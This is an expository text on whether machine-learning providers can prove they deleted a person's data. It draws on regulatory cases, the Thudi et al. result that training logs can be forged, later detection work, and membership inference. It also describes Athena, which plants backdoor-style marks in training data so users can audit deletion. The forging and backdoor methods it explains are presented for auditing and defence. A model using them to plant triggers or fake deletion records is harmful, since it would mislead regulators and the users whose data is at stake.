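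That August, Kind announced in the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) that further action was not warranted. The deletion order still stood, but Clearview had never shown that it complied, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Australia Calls Off Clearview AI Investigation Despite Lack of Compliance* pointed out. The French authority had taken an easier route in 2023, when it penalised the company simply for failing to send proof.

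According to the regulators' summaries, these orders covered pictures and data about individual faces. None required Clearview to delete or retrain the model that turns a picture into numbers. The Clearview case therefore supports Lin and colleagues' claim about companies that resist deletion, but like the Everalbum case, it concerns stored data.

### What 32 authorities found about erasure

Everalbum and Clearview are known for behaving badly, so their cases provide little evidence about ordinary organisations. The EDPB's coordinated action on erasure provides broader evidence. During 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests. Nine of them opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 collected facts, mostly through a questionnaire. The authorities contacted nearly 8,000 controllers and received answers from 764, including 431 public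 bodies.

Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it as high, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The authorities identified seven recurring problems:

- missing or outdated internal procedures;
- inadequate staff training;
- insufficient information for data subjects;
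- misuse of the legal exceptions;
- unclear retention periods;
- failure to deal with back-ups;
- weak anonymisation.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups. Many controllers had no procedure for deleting data from them and waited for a newer copy to overwrite the old one. Some said they had anonymised data instead of deleting it, but they had only masked parts of a record or replaced names with codes. A few confused closing an account with erasing the person's data, much as Everalbum had done.

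The rating probably makes controllers in general look better than they are. Answering was voluntary in many countries, and the EDPB lists fear of an investigation as one possible reason some controllers did not respond. The sample is also a poor guide to companies that handle many requests, since most respondents had received none in the previous two years.

For the EDPB's report, the authorities looked at databases, email, back-ups and paperwork. The report's seven problems and its recommendations all concern these, and its main text does not mention trained models. It recommends that controllers verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and it praises software that automatically creates a record as proof of deletion. Such a record can show that a program removed a row from a table, but not that the row has stopped influencing a model.

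### Whether breaches are hidden and profitable

Two cases support premise 2, that outsiders cannot see a breach, even though the data involved were much easier to find than a photograph's influence on a model's weights. Thousands of Ever users could not tell that their photos were still on a server, and a national regulator with a binding order could not say whether Clearview had deleted anything.

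But in none of these cases did a provider falsely claim to have removed someone's data from a model. Providers may have made few such claims so far, or false claims may have gone undetected, as we would expect if the premise were true. The lack of cases is consistent with both explanations, so it should not count as evidence for the premise. The stronger support is technical and comes from what people can and cannot learn by examining a finished model.

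The evidence that providers gain from not complying (premise 3) is more mixed. Retraining a large model costs money, and so does building a system that makes deletion cheap. The loss of accuracy depends on how much data the provider has to remove. Lin and colleagues use a theoretical bound, derived for a simple class of models, on the extra error that certified unlearning causes. If η is the share of the training data to be deleted and ε is the certification limit, then

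extra error ≤ G · η² / ε

where G depends on the model. For the same ε, deleting 1% of the data could cost 100 million times as much accuracy as deleting one record in a million. Marta's few photographs among millions would therefore give the company almost no reason to worry about accuracy. The incentive becomes serious when many people ask at once, or when a regulator rules that a whole source of data was unlawful.

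Regulators have documented the commercial value of data that companies should have deleted. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long, and of keeping some transcripts after parents had asked for deletion. The Federal Trade Commission said the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $25 million. Clearview AI also has a commercial reason to keep data, because it sells access to a database of faces and every deletion makes that service a little worse.

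Everalbum fits the premise about incentives less well. The FTC alleged no motive for keeping the photos of people who had left, and the company gained no accuracy from them because it excluded them from its new training sets. It may never have written the code to delete them. Many of the failures in the European survey also look like neglect. That weakens the claim about incentives but not the case for evidence, because a provider that has forgotten its back-ups can tell Marta in good faith, but wrongly, that her data are gone.

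### One record or a whole process

Marta and a regulator need different kinds of checkable evidence. Marta needs evidence about particular photographs in a particular model. It must be free or inexpensive and in a form she can understand or give to somebody she trusts, and the company must be able to provide it without exposing other people's data. A regulator wants to know whether the company's procedure works for everyone who asks, including people who will never complain.

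Evidence that satisfies one of them may be of little use to the other. Suppose the company has handled 10,000 requests and a regulator can reliably check any of them. It checks 300 at random and finds no failures. If 1% or more of all the deletions had failed, a sample of that size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But almost 100 deletions could still have failed, including Marta's. Conversely, the regulator would learn nothing about the other 9,999 requests from a perfect proof that her photographs were deleted, because the company could take great care over people who complain and ignore everybody else.

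The existing orders mostly provide the kind of evidence a regulator needs. Everalbum's sworn statements covered all the photos together, and no user received an answer about their own. The French order against Clearview did more for individuals. EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) explains that before deleting the data, the company had to answer the access requests it had received, so that people could learn what it held about them.

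The two needs can also require different records. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, claimed that it was impossible to tell whether any of the company's pictures showed an Australian citizen or resident, according to InnovationAus' *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach*. Clearview's business is finding pictures of a person from a photograph, so it could search for any Australian who sent one in. But if Ton-That was right, it could not find all Australians, which the regulator had ordered it to do. Everalbum, by contrast, had used IP addresses to leave residents of certain US states and the EU out of some training sets. The method was imperfect, but the company could apply it to a whole group because it had kept the addresses.

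This supports the claim that a provider has to prepare its evidence in advance (premise 5), with some exceptions. A company that deletes a whole model only has to know which models used the data. A company that still has its training data can create the missing evidence by retraining under supervision. The premise is strongest for a provider that wants to keep its model, remove one person's influence from it and prove the removal later.

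### The argument from ordinary accountability

An opponent can accept that Marta has a right to erasure, that she cannot see a breach and that the company might profit from one, and still argue that her right means something without special evidence. Most legal duties protect people who cannot check whether they are being met. Diners cannot see how a restaurant stores its meat, and patients cannot see how a factory makes their pills. Governments enforce such duties by making businesses keep records, punishing false statements and sending inspectors, without requiring, for example, a mathematical proof that a bank has shredded a former customer's file.

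Penalties can also make up for a low chance of detection. If Marta's company would save €2 million by ignoring deletion requests and risks a €20 million fine, ignoring them pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Employees raise that chance, because training a large model involves many engineers, any of whom might talk to a journalist or a regulator. Whoever signs a false sworn statement also risks prison.

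The Everalbum case supports this view. Without cryptography or statistical tests, the FTC found out that the company had compiled four training sets, when it had compiled them, which faces its scripts had selected, and what happened to each resulting model. Once the order was final, the company faced civil penalties for each violation, in addition to the risk of perjury charges. On this view, a legislature that wants better compliance should give regulators more staff and the power to impose larger fines before it asks providers for a new kind of proof, because those measures would help with every kind of data.

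One reply is that inspection works when the inspector can compare the records with something else. A tax inspector, for example, checks invoices against bank statements and customers' accounts. For stored photos, the FTC could have ordered a search of the servers. For a model, the inspector has a file of numbers and the company's account of how it was trained, and no obvious way to check one against the other. Even a detailed training log may not be enough, because a mathematical result on forging shows that a provider can sometimes list different data from what it used and still arrive at the same model.

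Sworn statements have a different weakness. They deter lies but not mistakes. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues described earlier, most of the unlearning methods left behind features that could be used to recover the forgotten ability. An engineer who applied such a method and saw the model's accuracy on the forget set drop to zero could honestly swear that the data were gone. A perjury charge would rightly fail, but the data might still influence the model.

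The penalties are also smaller in practice than in theory. The FTC told the World Privacy Forum that the law did not allow it to seek a civil penalty from Everalbum for a first offence. In Europe, the example fines in the EDPB's report are far below the legal maximum. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000 for several violations, including a failure to delete data. A large provider would surely face more. But authorities may also close a complaint without any sanction if the controller complies during the investigation, and the Irish authority settles most of its complaints amicably. So a provider could wait until somebody complains and lose little by the delay.

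More money and larger fines would fix some of this, as the opponent says, but they would not give an inspector anything to compare a model with or help an honest provider discover its own mistakes. Ordinary accountability also depends on preparation. Auditors can examine a company's finances because the law requires the company to keep books from its first day of trading, in a form that lets them trace each entry to a receipt. The FTC could reconstruct Everalbum's training sets because the company still knew how it had compiled them.

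The word "empty" in premise 4 is therefore too strong. A right to erasure enforced through sworn statements and occasional inspections still has some force, especially against a provider with honest staff and a reputation to lose. But the right is weaker for a model than for a photo on a server, because an inspector can look for the photo. How much weaker it is depends on whether an auditor with full access to the model and its training records could determine what data the model learned from.

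## Why a finished model cannot prove that data was deleted

Suppose the auditor in Marta's case can see the model's weights, the code and the company's records of the training run. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this evidence would still not prove a deletion, because different training data can produce the same model. They conclude that a provider cannot support a deletion claim with the finished weights and can only show that it followed a particular procedure. Much of the case for auditable deletion rests on this argument, although later papers dispute how much it matters in practice.

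### How different data lead to the same weights

A batch is the set of records the algorithm uses in one training step. For each record, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then averages these gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Different batches can have the same average gradient.

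The smallest example is a model with one weight, w, that should end up close to the values y in its training data. The error on a record is ½(w − y)², which makes the gradient w − y. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.5. Training on the batch {2, 6} gives

average gradient = ((0 − 2) + (0 − 6)) / 2 = −4

new weight = 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = 2

Training on {3, 5} instead gives

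average gradient = ((0 − 3) + (0 − 5)) / 2 = −4

new weight = 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = 2

Nobody can tell from the final weight whether the model learned from the record y = 2. More training would not help, because in this model only the average of a batch matters. If all later steps use the same data, the two runs will continue to have the same weight.

Suppose the provider trained on {2, 6}, the record y = 2 belongs to Marta, and she asks for its deletion. If "deleted" means that training without her record could have produced the model's weight, the provider has already complied. It can leave the weight unchanged and point out that training on {3, 5} produces the same one. Thudi and colleagues use this absurd result to argue against approximate unlearning methods that measure success by how close the adjusted weights are to retrained ones.

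They compare the model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder could hand over an identical brick from another friend and leave the castle standing. Few people would object to that. But a builder who is good at painting could make any brick look like the one in the castle, and so would never have to take the castle apart.

### What a training log adds

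An auditor might argue that the weight is ambiguous only because nobody recorded how training produced it. The provider could keep a training log of the model's saved states and the data used at each step. Thudi and colleagues take this idea from "proof of learning", a method for showing that somebody did the work of training a model.

Let wᵢ be the weights before step i, Bᵢ the batch for that step, and g(w, B) the weights that one training step produces from w and B. A log is valid with tolerance τ if, at every step,

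‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, Bᵢ)‖ ≤ τ

The bars stand for the distance between two lists of weights. To check the log, the auditor loads each saved state, repeats the step with the listed batch and compares the result with the next saved state. Some tolerance is usually necessary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they are added slightly changes the sum, and graphics processors add numbers in whichever order is fastest at the time.

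In the one-weight example, a log that lists {3, 5} for the first step is valid even with zero tolerance. A log that lists {3, 5.01} gives a weight of 2.0025, so it passes if τ is 0.01 and fails if τ is 0.001.

Forging means presenting a training log that lists different data from what the provider used but still leads to the same model. Proof of learning was designed to guard against people who steal a model, and forging is harder for them. A thief has only the final weights and must invent a plausible route to them, which is about as hard as training the model. A provider already has a complete, valid log and only has to attribute the steps that involved Marta's photographs to other data. A valid log that omits her photographs therefore does not prove that the company retrained without them.

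### The existence theorem

Forging is harder in a real network than in the one-weight model. A network with ten million weights has ten million averages at each step, and a substitute batch would have to match all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues get around this in theory by making the batches very large. Two opinion polls of a million people each will give almost the same average even if nobody took part in both, and two large batches of training data will likewise give almost the same averages even if they share no examples.

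To make this precise, suppose that all records are independent draws from one distribution. Let μ be the weights that a step produces on average, and σ² the variance of the result for a single record, summed over all the weights. Averaging over a batch of b records reduces the variance to σ²/b. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

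Pr[a batch's result is at least τ/2 away from μ] ≤ q, where q = 4σ²/(bτ²)

If two batches both land within τ/2 of μ, their results are within τ of each other, so either could appear in the log. Now take a second dataset of n batches, and suppose that training on the first dataset could produce α different logs of at most m steps each. The probability that the second dataset can replace the first in every one of those logs is at least

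[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα)

Here σ² is the largest variance at any state in the logs. As b grows, q approaches zero and the whole expression approaches 1.

The existence theorem follows from this. It assumes that the provider can choose the batch size freely and draw unlimited new records from a distribution in which each individual record has probability zero. Then, for every tolerance above zero and almost every dataset D, there is a larger finite dataset containing D that the provider could forge using a dataset that shares no records with the larger one.

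Thudi and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in batches, nobody can define deletion from weights or logs alone, because training with a record and training without it can produce the same log. In a supporting experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits, they found substitute batches with a recomputation error below 10⁻⁴. A deletion claim must therefore concern the procedure. The provider has to use a procedure that removes the data's influence and give auditors evidence that it carried the procedure out. Thudi and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, whose guarantees also apply to the method of analysis and not to any single result.

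### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that suitable datasets exist, but this doesn't mean that anyone could forge the log of a particular deployed model. It applies only to some larger dataset that contains D, not to D. By the time Marta complains, her company has already fixed its dataset and batch size.

The batches may also have to be enormous. If σ is 0.01 and the auditor's tolerance is 10⁻⁶, bringing q down to 1% for just one step takes a batch of 40 billion records. Much smaller batches may work, because Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound, but experiments would have to show that they do. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show what forgeable datasets look like.

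The conclusion required only one counterexample, because one is enough to defeat a definition. An auditor, however, needs to know whether this provider could have found other data that fit this log. Cryptographers also distinguish between whether a match exists and whether anyone can find it. A cryptographic fingerprint is much shorter than the files it identifies, so some different files must share a fingerprint. The fingerprint is still useful as long as nobody can find two such files.

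The conclusion that unlearning is undefined also goes further than the argument, which shows only that weights cannot certify deletion. The certified definition introduced earlier already concerns procedures rather than a single set of weights, since it compares how often two procedures produce each possible result.

The one-weight model shows the difference. Suppose the training data are {2, 3, 5, 6}, and the provider's procedure is to pick two records at random and take one step from w = 0. There are six equally likely batches:

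| Batch | Final weight | Could training without the record 2 give this weight? |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 1.25 | No |
| {2, 5} | 1.75 | No |
| {2, 6} | 2 | Yes, with {3, 5} |
| {3, 5} | 2 | Yes |
| {3, 6} | 2.25 | Yes |
| {5, 6} | 2.75 | Yes |

A third of the runs on all four records end at 2, and so do a third of the runs on {3, 5, 6}, so a weight of 2 gives an auditor no evidence either way. But if a provider's "unlearning" procedure is to do nothing, a third of its models will have a weight of 1.25 or 1.75, which retraining never produces. No value of ε can make up for this, so the procedure meets the (ε, δ) definition only if δ is at least 1/3. The definition therefore rejects doing nothing as a procedure, even though an auditor could not object to a single model with a weight of 2.

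The table also shows that a finished model can sometimes disprove a deletion claim, even though it cannot prove one. If the auditor knows how the provider trains and finds a weight of 1.25, the record 2 must have been in the batch.

Thudi and colleagues consider the objection that some definitions of unlearning compare distributions of models. They reply that a provider could choose the retraining batches so that even the distribution of results matched. But that would be a new training procedure, and the certified definition compares unlearning with retraining by the original one. Thudi and colleagues also accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, and ask only for a further check that the provider used the certified method. Their claim that the result invalidates all existing approximate approaches is therefore fair only for methods that judge success by the final weights.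 Researchers have continued to develop certified methods for the batch training that the theorem covers, as in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning*.

Definitions based on procedures also have problems. *Forget Unlearning* points out that people may decide whether to delete their data after seeing a published model. Suppose Marta's friends agree to withdraw their own pictures if the model recognises her. Which pictures remain then depends on what the model learned from hers. Even if the company retrains from scratch without her photographs, as the definition of exact unlearning requires, the new model could still reveal something about her.

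### Whether forging does any harm

If training without Marta's photographs could have produced exactly the same weights, the model may pose little risk to her. Thudi and colleagues also note this. Forging is easiest when every batch has nearly the average effect, and such a run probably reveals less about individual records.

This is reassuring only if the substitute data have nothing to do with her. Suppose that instead of Marta's file, the log lists an almost identical picture that a friend took a second later. The model has still learned the same things about her face. *zkUnlearner* (2025) treats forging as a way to keep the influence of deleted data in a model, and adds defences against forging to a system for proving that a provider carried out a deletion.

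If the model reveals nothing about anybody, the company could argue that the model is legally anonymous instead of claiming that it deleted the data. If the company forges a log anyway, it makes a false statement to a regulator, whether or not the model harms Marta.

### Whether a forged log would pass an audit

Two years after the original argument, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to prove that forging is sometimes impossible, in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They found conditions that an auditor can check at a saved state of the model. If the conditions hold, no other set of records from the data could have produced exactly the same step. In a talk about this work, Baluta used the term "collision-resistant", which cryptographers apply to a fingerprint whose duplicates nobody can find, and suggested that courts could use such a test in copyright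 disputes over training data.

The conditions held at every sampled state. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) lists 55 of these states, from three small image classifiers. But the result concerns exact matches, so it helps only an auditor who allows no error. Baluta and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that, given the original hardware, software and random seeds, a computer should repeat each step exactly, so any difference is suspicious.

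Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the auditor lacks the original hardware, so they measured how large honest errors are. They trained four models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text, then recomputed each training step ten times and recorded the largest difference. With ordinary numerical precision, this difference never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. For the kind of digit classifier that Thudi and colleagues used, it was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on another. A forged step with an error of 10⁻⁴ would therefore be easy to distinguish from an honest one.

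Next they tried the published forging methods on the same training runs. When the methods had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones, at ordinary precision and with one of two faster, less precise number formats. With the other format, the errors were about 100 times larger. They concluded that an informed auditor could detect all existing attacks.

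Forged and honest errors were closer in size when only one record in a batch had to be removed, as after a typical deletion request. Some forged steps then had errors only about ten times larger than honest ones, while others had errors nearly 100,000 times larger. With the least precise number format, a few forged errors were as small as honest ones. But a provider cannot choose which steps to forge. If training passed over the data 20 times, Marta's photograph appears in 20 batches, and the auditor needs to catch only one bad substitution.

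Suliman and colleagues also found that a record is easier to replace when the model makes little error on it, because its gradient is then small. Forging works badly early in training, when errors are large. A plain passport-style picture of Marta may therefore be easier to replace than a blurred side view. If so, the hardest records to replace would often be the unusual ones that models tend to memorise, although the experiments did not test this directly.

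All of this depends on the auditor choosing the right tolerance. Suppose the auditor measures honest errors of 10⁻⁸ on one type of processor and sets the tolerance there. An honest provider who trained on a different type might produce differences of up to 10⁻⁶, and the auditor would wrongly reject the log. A looser tolerance would avoid this but make a forged log more likely to pass. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) still describes forged logs as reliable enough to defeat verification, but one of its examples is a tolerance of 10⁻³, about a thousand times the largest honest error that Suliman and colleagues measured at ordinary precision.

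Better engineering could make the choice easier. Suliman and colleagues eliminated the error on identical hardware and software by switching off the feature that picks the fastest order of operations, but differences between types of processor remained. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, addresses these differences. If auditors could remove them, the theorem's assumption of a tolerance above zero would no longer hold.

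### Why an exact substitute is hard to find

A provider could defeat even the strictest auditor with a substitute batch that has exactly the same average gradient. Suliman and colleagues examined when such batches exist. For fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, they proved that exact forging is impossible if each batch contains a single record. With larger batches, there can be infinitely many alternatives. If each record has d numbers, the first layer has h units and the batch has b records, alternatives exist whenever

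d · b > h · (d + b)

For images of 784 pixels and a first layer of 100 units, that means batches of at least 115 images.

Almost all of these alternatives are useless to a forger because they are not images. Each pixel value in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, but the alternatives can contain any number, including negative ones.

We can see why this matters if we add a second weight to the one-weight example. The new weight learns the average of y², so a substitute batch must match both the average of the records and the average of their squares. The batch {1, 4, 7} has averages of 4 and 22. Infinitely many other batches of three numbers have the same two averages, such as {5.73, 5.73, 0.54} (rounded). But if the records must be whole numbers, {1, 4, 7} is the only solution, and an auditor who sees that batch in the log knows that the record 1 was there.

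Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid substitute may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models. They have not proved this, and they call for research into stronger attacks. Thudi and colleagues had already predicted an arms race between forging and verification. An auditor who accepts a log today is assuming that the provider has no better forging method than the published ones.

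### How rare suitable substitutes are

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the problem without relying on any particular attack. They ask how much of the space of all possible records could replace a given record at one training step. For linear regression and a simple neural network, they proved that the share is small and shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance. For a broad class of smoother models, they proved that, for a small enough tolerance,

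volume of possible substitutes ≤ C · τ^((d − r)/2)

Here d is again the number of values that describe a record, and r is an upper bound on the number of directions in which changing the record barely affects its gradient. C depends on the model and the data but not on the tolerance. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance 100 times stricter reduces this limit by a factor of 10²⁰.

Someone who draws records at random from a realistic distribution will therefore almost never find a substitute. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to construct unusual data, and that an auditor might detect this by running statistical tests on the logged batches. They propose such tests but do not try them.

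The step from "rare" to "detectable" is the weakest part of their argument. In the one-weight example, the pairs that can replace {2, 6} are those that add up to 8. They form a line in the plane of all pairs, and a line has no area, so a random pair of real numbers would practically never be on it. But anyone can name such a pair, for example {3, 5}, which does not look unusual. A forger searches for substitutes on purpose, so the probability of finding one by accident is a poor measure of the risk.

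The proof has other limitations, most of which the authors state. They assume that a record's gradient changes noticeably in at least some directions when the record changes, and they note that r is generally hard to determine. The factor C can also grow very quickly with d, so for data as complex as photographs the limit may be informative only at extremely small tolerances. The analysis covers only substitutions that work in a single step, so it leaves open whether a provider could let the weights drift slightly and correct them later.

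In Marta's case, the problem is worst with large batches. If a provider replaces one record in a batch of a million, the average gradient changes by one millionth of the difference between the two records' gradients. In the one-weight model, replacing a 2 with a 3 in such a batch changes the new weight by 0.0000005, within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that any record will eventually work as a substitute as the batch grows. The provider could then list a stranger's ordinary photograph in place of Marta's, and a test for unusual data would find nothing.

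This agrees with the original theorem, which also relied on large batches. Her photograph has very little effect on any one step in such a run, but the run uses it again in every pass through the data, and a tolerance on each step does not limit the combined effect.

### What an auditor can still rely on

The replies from 2023 to 2025 all assume that the auditor has a training log, so the original argument still holds for an auditor who has only the finished weights. Because a log is evidence about the procedure, the replies also support auditing the procedure rather than the weights. They correct Thudi and colleagues mainly on how strong the evidence from a log is. For the models tested so far, an auditor who knows the size of honest errors can detect most forged logs, though their detection is least certain when one record is missing from a large batch.

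An auditor must also know where the log begins. Suliman and colleagues point out that a log accounts for all the training data only if the initial weights are random. In the one-weight model, a provider could train on {2, 6}, reach a weight of 2 and start its log there. Every step in the log would be genuine, but the record 2 would never appear in it. Companies often have legitimate reasons to start from an existing model, and then the auditor needs that model's log too.

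Checking every step of training means repeating the whole run, which Suliman and colleagues consider impossible in some cases, such as large language models trained on web data. Thudi and colleagues suggested verifiable computation, which lets a provider prove that it performed a calculation correctly. They said this would need controls on where the data came from. If the company kept no log when it trained on Marta's photographs, the auditor can only supervise a new training run or look for traces of them in the model's behaviour.

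## Testing a model for traces of deleted data

An auditor without a training log can still send inputs to the model and study the answers. Some services return only a label, such as a person's name, while others add a confidence score. The auditor compares these answers with those that a model trained without the deleted data would probably give.

These tests can refute a deletion claim but cannot prove one. Each test looks for one kind of trace. If it finds a trace that would hardly ever appear in a model retrained without the data, the claim is almost certainly false. If it finds nothing, the data may be gone, but the test may also be too weak, or the model may contain a different kind of trace.

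To refute a deletion claim, an auditor also needs to know how a model trained without the data would respond. Suppose the company removes Marta's file from the training set, but a friend's almost identical picture of her stays in. The model may still be unusually confident about Marta's file, and a careless auditor would wrongly accuse the company of not deleting it.

### What membership inference can tell an auditor

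Membership inference is a statistical test for whether a record was in the training data. An auditor using it can accuse a provider that did delete the data (a false alarm) or clear one that kept it (a miss). Demanding stronger evidence makes false alarms rarer but misses more common.

*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) measured both error rates, misses and false alarms, on image and text classifiers. It used a simple membership test, which counts a record as training data if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and combined the results for 30 records. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the test missed between 71.5% and 99.8% of the cases in which the provider had kept the data. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it missed between 3% and 85%, but an auditor who accepts that false alarm rate will accuse one honest provider in ten.

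The test did worst on models that had learned general patterns well, because these respond to new examples much as they do to training examples. One classifier of handwritten digits correctly classified 99.8% of its training images and 99.0% of new ones, so there was almost no difference for the test to detect. The test did best on a classifier of newsgroup messages, whose accuracy fell from 97% on training messages to 81% on new ones. An auditor would therefore be more likely to find traces of a picture that the model had to memorise, such as Marta's blurred side view.

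Many stronger membership tests require the auditor to train a set of comparison models, which takes a lot of compute if the target model is large. Another test compares the model's answers before and after the deletion. Marta could save the service's answers to her photographs before she sends her request and repeat the queries afterwards. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* classes this as a separate kind of test because it needs access to both versions of the model. A change in the answers would be weak evidence, though, since the company may have updated the model for other reasons.

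Lawyers in copyright disputes face a similar problem when they try to show that a developer trained a model on a particular book. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal told a symposium in Darmstadt that membership inference can provide evidence of this but not definitive proof.

### Marking data in advance

Sommer and colleagues' main proposal, a method called Athena, is meant to make the trace easier to find by letting users mark some of their data before they hand it over. It borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a model gives a chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret pattern.

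Suppose a user uploads labelled animal pictures to a service that trains a classifier on them. The test then has four steps:

1. She picks a secret mark, such as four white pixels in particular places, and a label at random, say "goat". She puts the mark on half of her pictures and labels those "goat", whatever they show. During training, the model learns to associate the mark with the label.
2. Before asking for deletion, she submits other pictures with the mark and notes how often the model answers "goat". She does the same with a different mark that the model has never seen. The two rates estimate how the model responds with her data and without them.
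3. She asks the provider to delete her data.
4. She submits marked pictures again and counts the "goat" answers. If there are too many, she concludes that the provider kept her data.

The second step also shows whether the test can work. If the model responds to her mark no more often than to the unfamiliar one, either the marking failed or the provider never trained on her pictures. She needs to send all her queries anonymously so that the provider cannot give her special answers.

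To see how reliable the count is, suppose that the model answers "goat" with probability 0.9 if her data are still in it and 0.1 if they are gone. She sends 10 queries and accuses the provider if at least 5 of the answers are "goat". Treating the queries as independent,

false alarm rate = Pr[at least 5 of 10, at probability 0.1] ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%

miss rate = Pr[at most 4 of 10, at probability 0.9] ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015%

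Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. If she accuses the provider at 3 answers, the false alarm rate rises to 7%, and if she waits for 7 answers, the miss rate rises to 1.3%. Making more queries reduces both rates.

A false alarm rate of 0.16% is low for one user but not for a large service. If 10,000 users tested a provider that had honoured every request, about 16 would still see 5 or more "goat" answers. A regulator who received 16 complaints out of 10,000 tests should therefore not conclude that the provider had broken the law.

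Sommer and colleagues tested Athena on six datasets. In the results below, 5% of users marked half their data, each test used 30 queries, and the false alarm rate was 0.1%. The last column gives the miss rate of the membership test described above, under the same conditions but without marks.

| Dataset | Response to the mark if the data were kept | Response if they were deleted | Miss rate with marks | Miss rate of the membership test |
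|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.6% | 11.0% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 99.8% |
| FEMNIST (digits grouped by writer) | 99.98% | 8.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 94.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 93.9% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 95.1% |
| AG News (news articles) | 95.6% | 26.5% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 98.1% |
| 20News (newsgroup messages) | 75.4% | 4.5% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 71.5% |

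The marks hardly affected the service's normal work. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.0% to 90.5%.

The miss rates with marks are too small to take literally, because the calculation assumes the average response rate for every user, and some marks work much better than others. When Sommer and colleagues allowed for these differences, a single user with 30 queries missed an ignored deletion request between 0.04% and 8.1% of the time, depending on the dataset (3.8% for CIFAR-10). Some users whose data had been left out of training also got a strong response, probably because somebody else had chosen a similar mark and the same label. Repeating the query does not help, because the model gives the same misleading answer each time. Pooling several users' results does help, and with three users the miss rate was at most 0.04% wherever the researchers could estimate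 it.

Providers may try to remove backdoors for ordinary security reasons. Three published defences reduced the response on CIFAR-10 from 96% to between 59% and 76%, but the average miss rate was still below 0.03%. Further training on new pictures weakened the response only slightly, but Sommer and colleagues recommend testing soon after the request because later data can overwrite a mark.

### What a missing mark leaves open

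Athena's error rates assume that the provider either removed the data or did nothing, but approximate unlearning can remove only part of the data's influence. Suppose a provider adjusts its model until the response to the mark drops from 0.9 to 0.2. That is still twice the 0.1 expected from a model that never saw the data, but with 10 queries and a threshold of 5, the provider passes 97% of the time. A user could detect the difference with more queries, but even a response of exactly 0.1 would only show that the mark was gone, and the model could still retain what it learned from her unmarked pictures.

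The larger limitation is that somebody has to plant the marks before training. Marta did not know that the company would use her photographs, so she had no reason to mark them. She also has too few photographs. When only one person in the digits experiment used marks, the miss rate was 3% with 50 marked images and negligible with 100. The user must also control the labels, which Marta cannot do if a company scrapes her pictures and labels them itself.

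Sommer and colleagues suggest that a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission could recruit volunteers to plant marked pictures with a company like Clearview AI, request deletion and check the result. These tests would give the regulator the evidence it needs about how the company handles requests from people it takes for ordinary users, but they would not show Marta what happened to her own pictures. The proposal also needs more testing for face recognition, because the six experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels, whereas a face recognition model compares lists of numbers.

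### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

A claim of certified unlearning is easier to refute than an ordinary deletion claim because it sets a limit, defined by ε and δ, on how well any test can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. A test that distinguishes them better than this limit allows refutes the claim.

Suppose an auditor examines many models, some unlearned and some retrained without the forget set, and tries to identify the unlearned ones. The auditor correctly flags 60% of the unlearned models and wrongly flags 1% of the retrained ones. With δ = 0, the definition requires the first rate to be at most e^ε times the second:

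0.60 ≤ e^ε × 0.01

ε ≥ ln(0.60 / 0.01) = ln 60 ≈ 4.1

A provider that claims ε = 1 for this procedure is therefore wrong. The true value of ε could be much higher than 4.1, because a better test might separate the models more clearly.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of models. If the 60% and the 1% came from 100 models of each kind, the true value could plausibly be as low as 49.7% for the first rate and as high as 5.4% for the second. The auditor could then claim, with 95% confidence, only that ε is at least 2.2. Proving a large ε this way would take a huge number of training runs.

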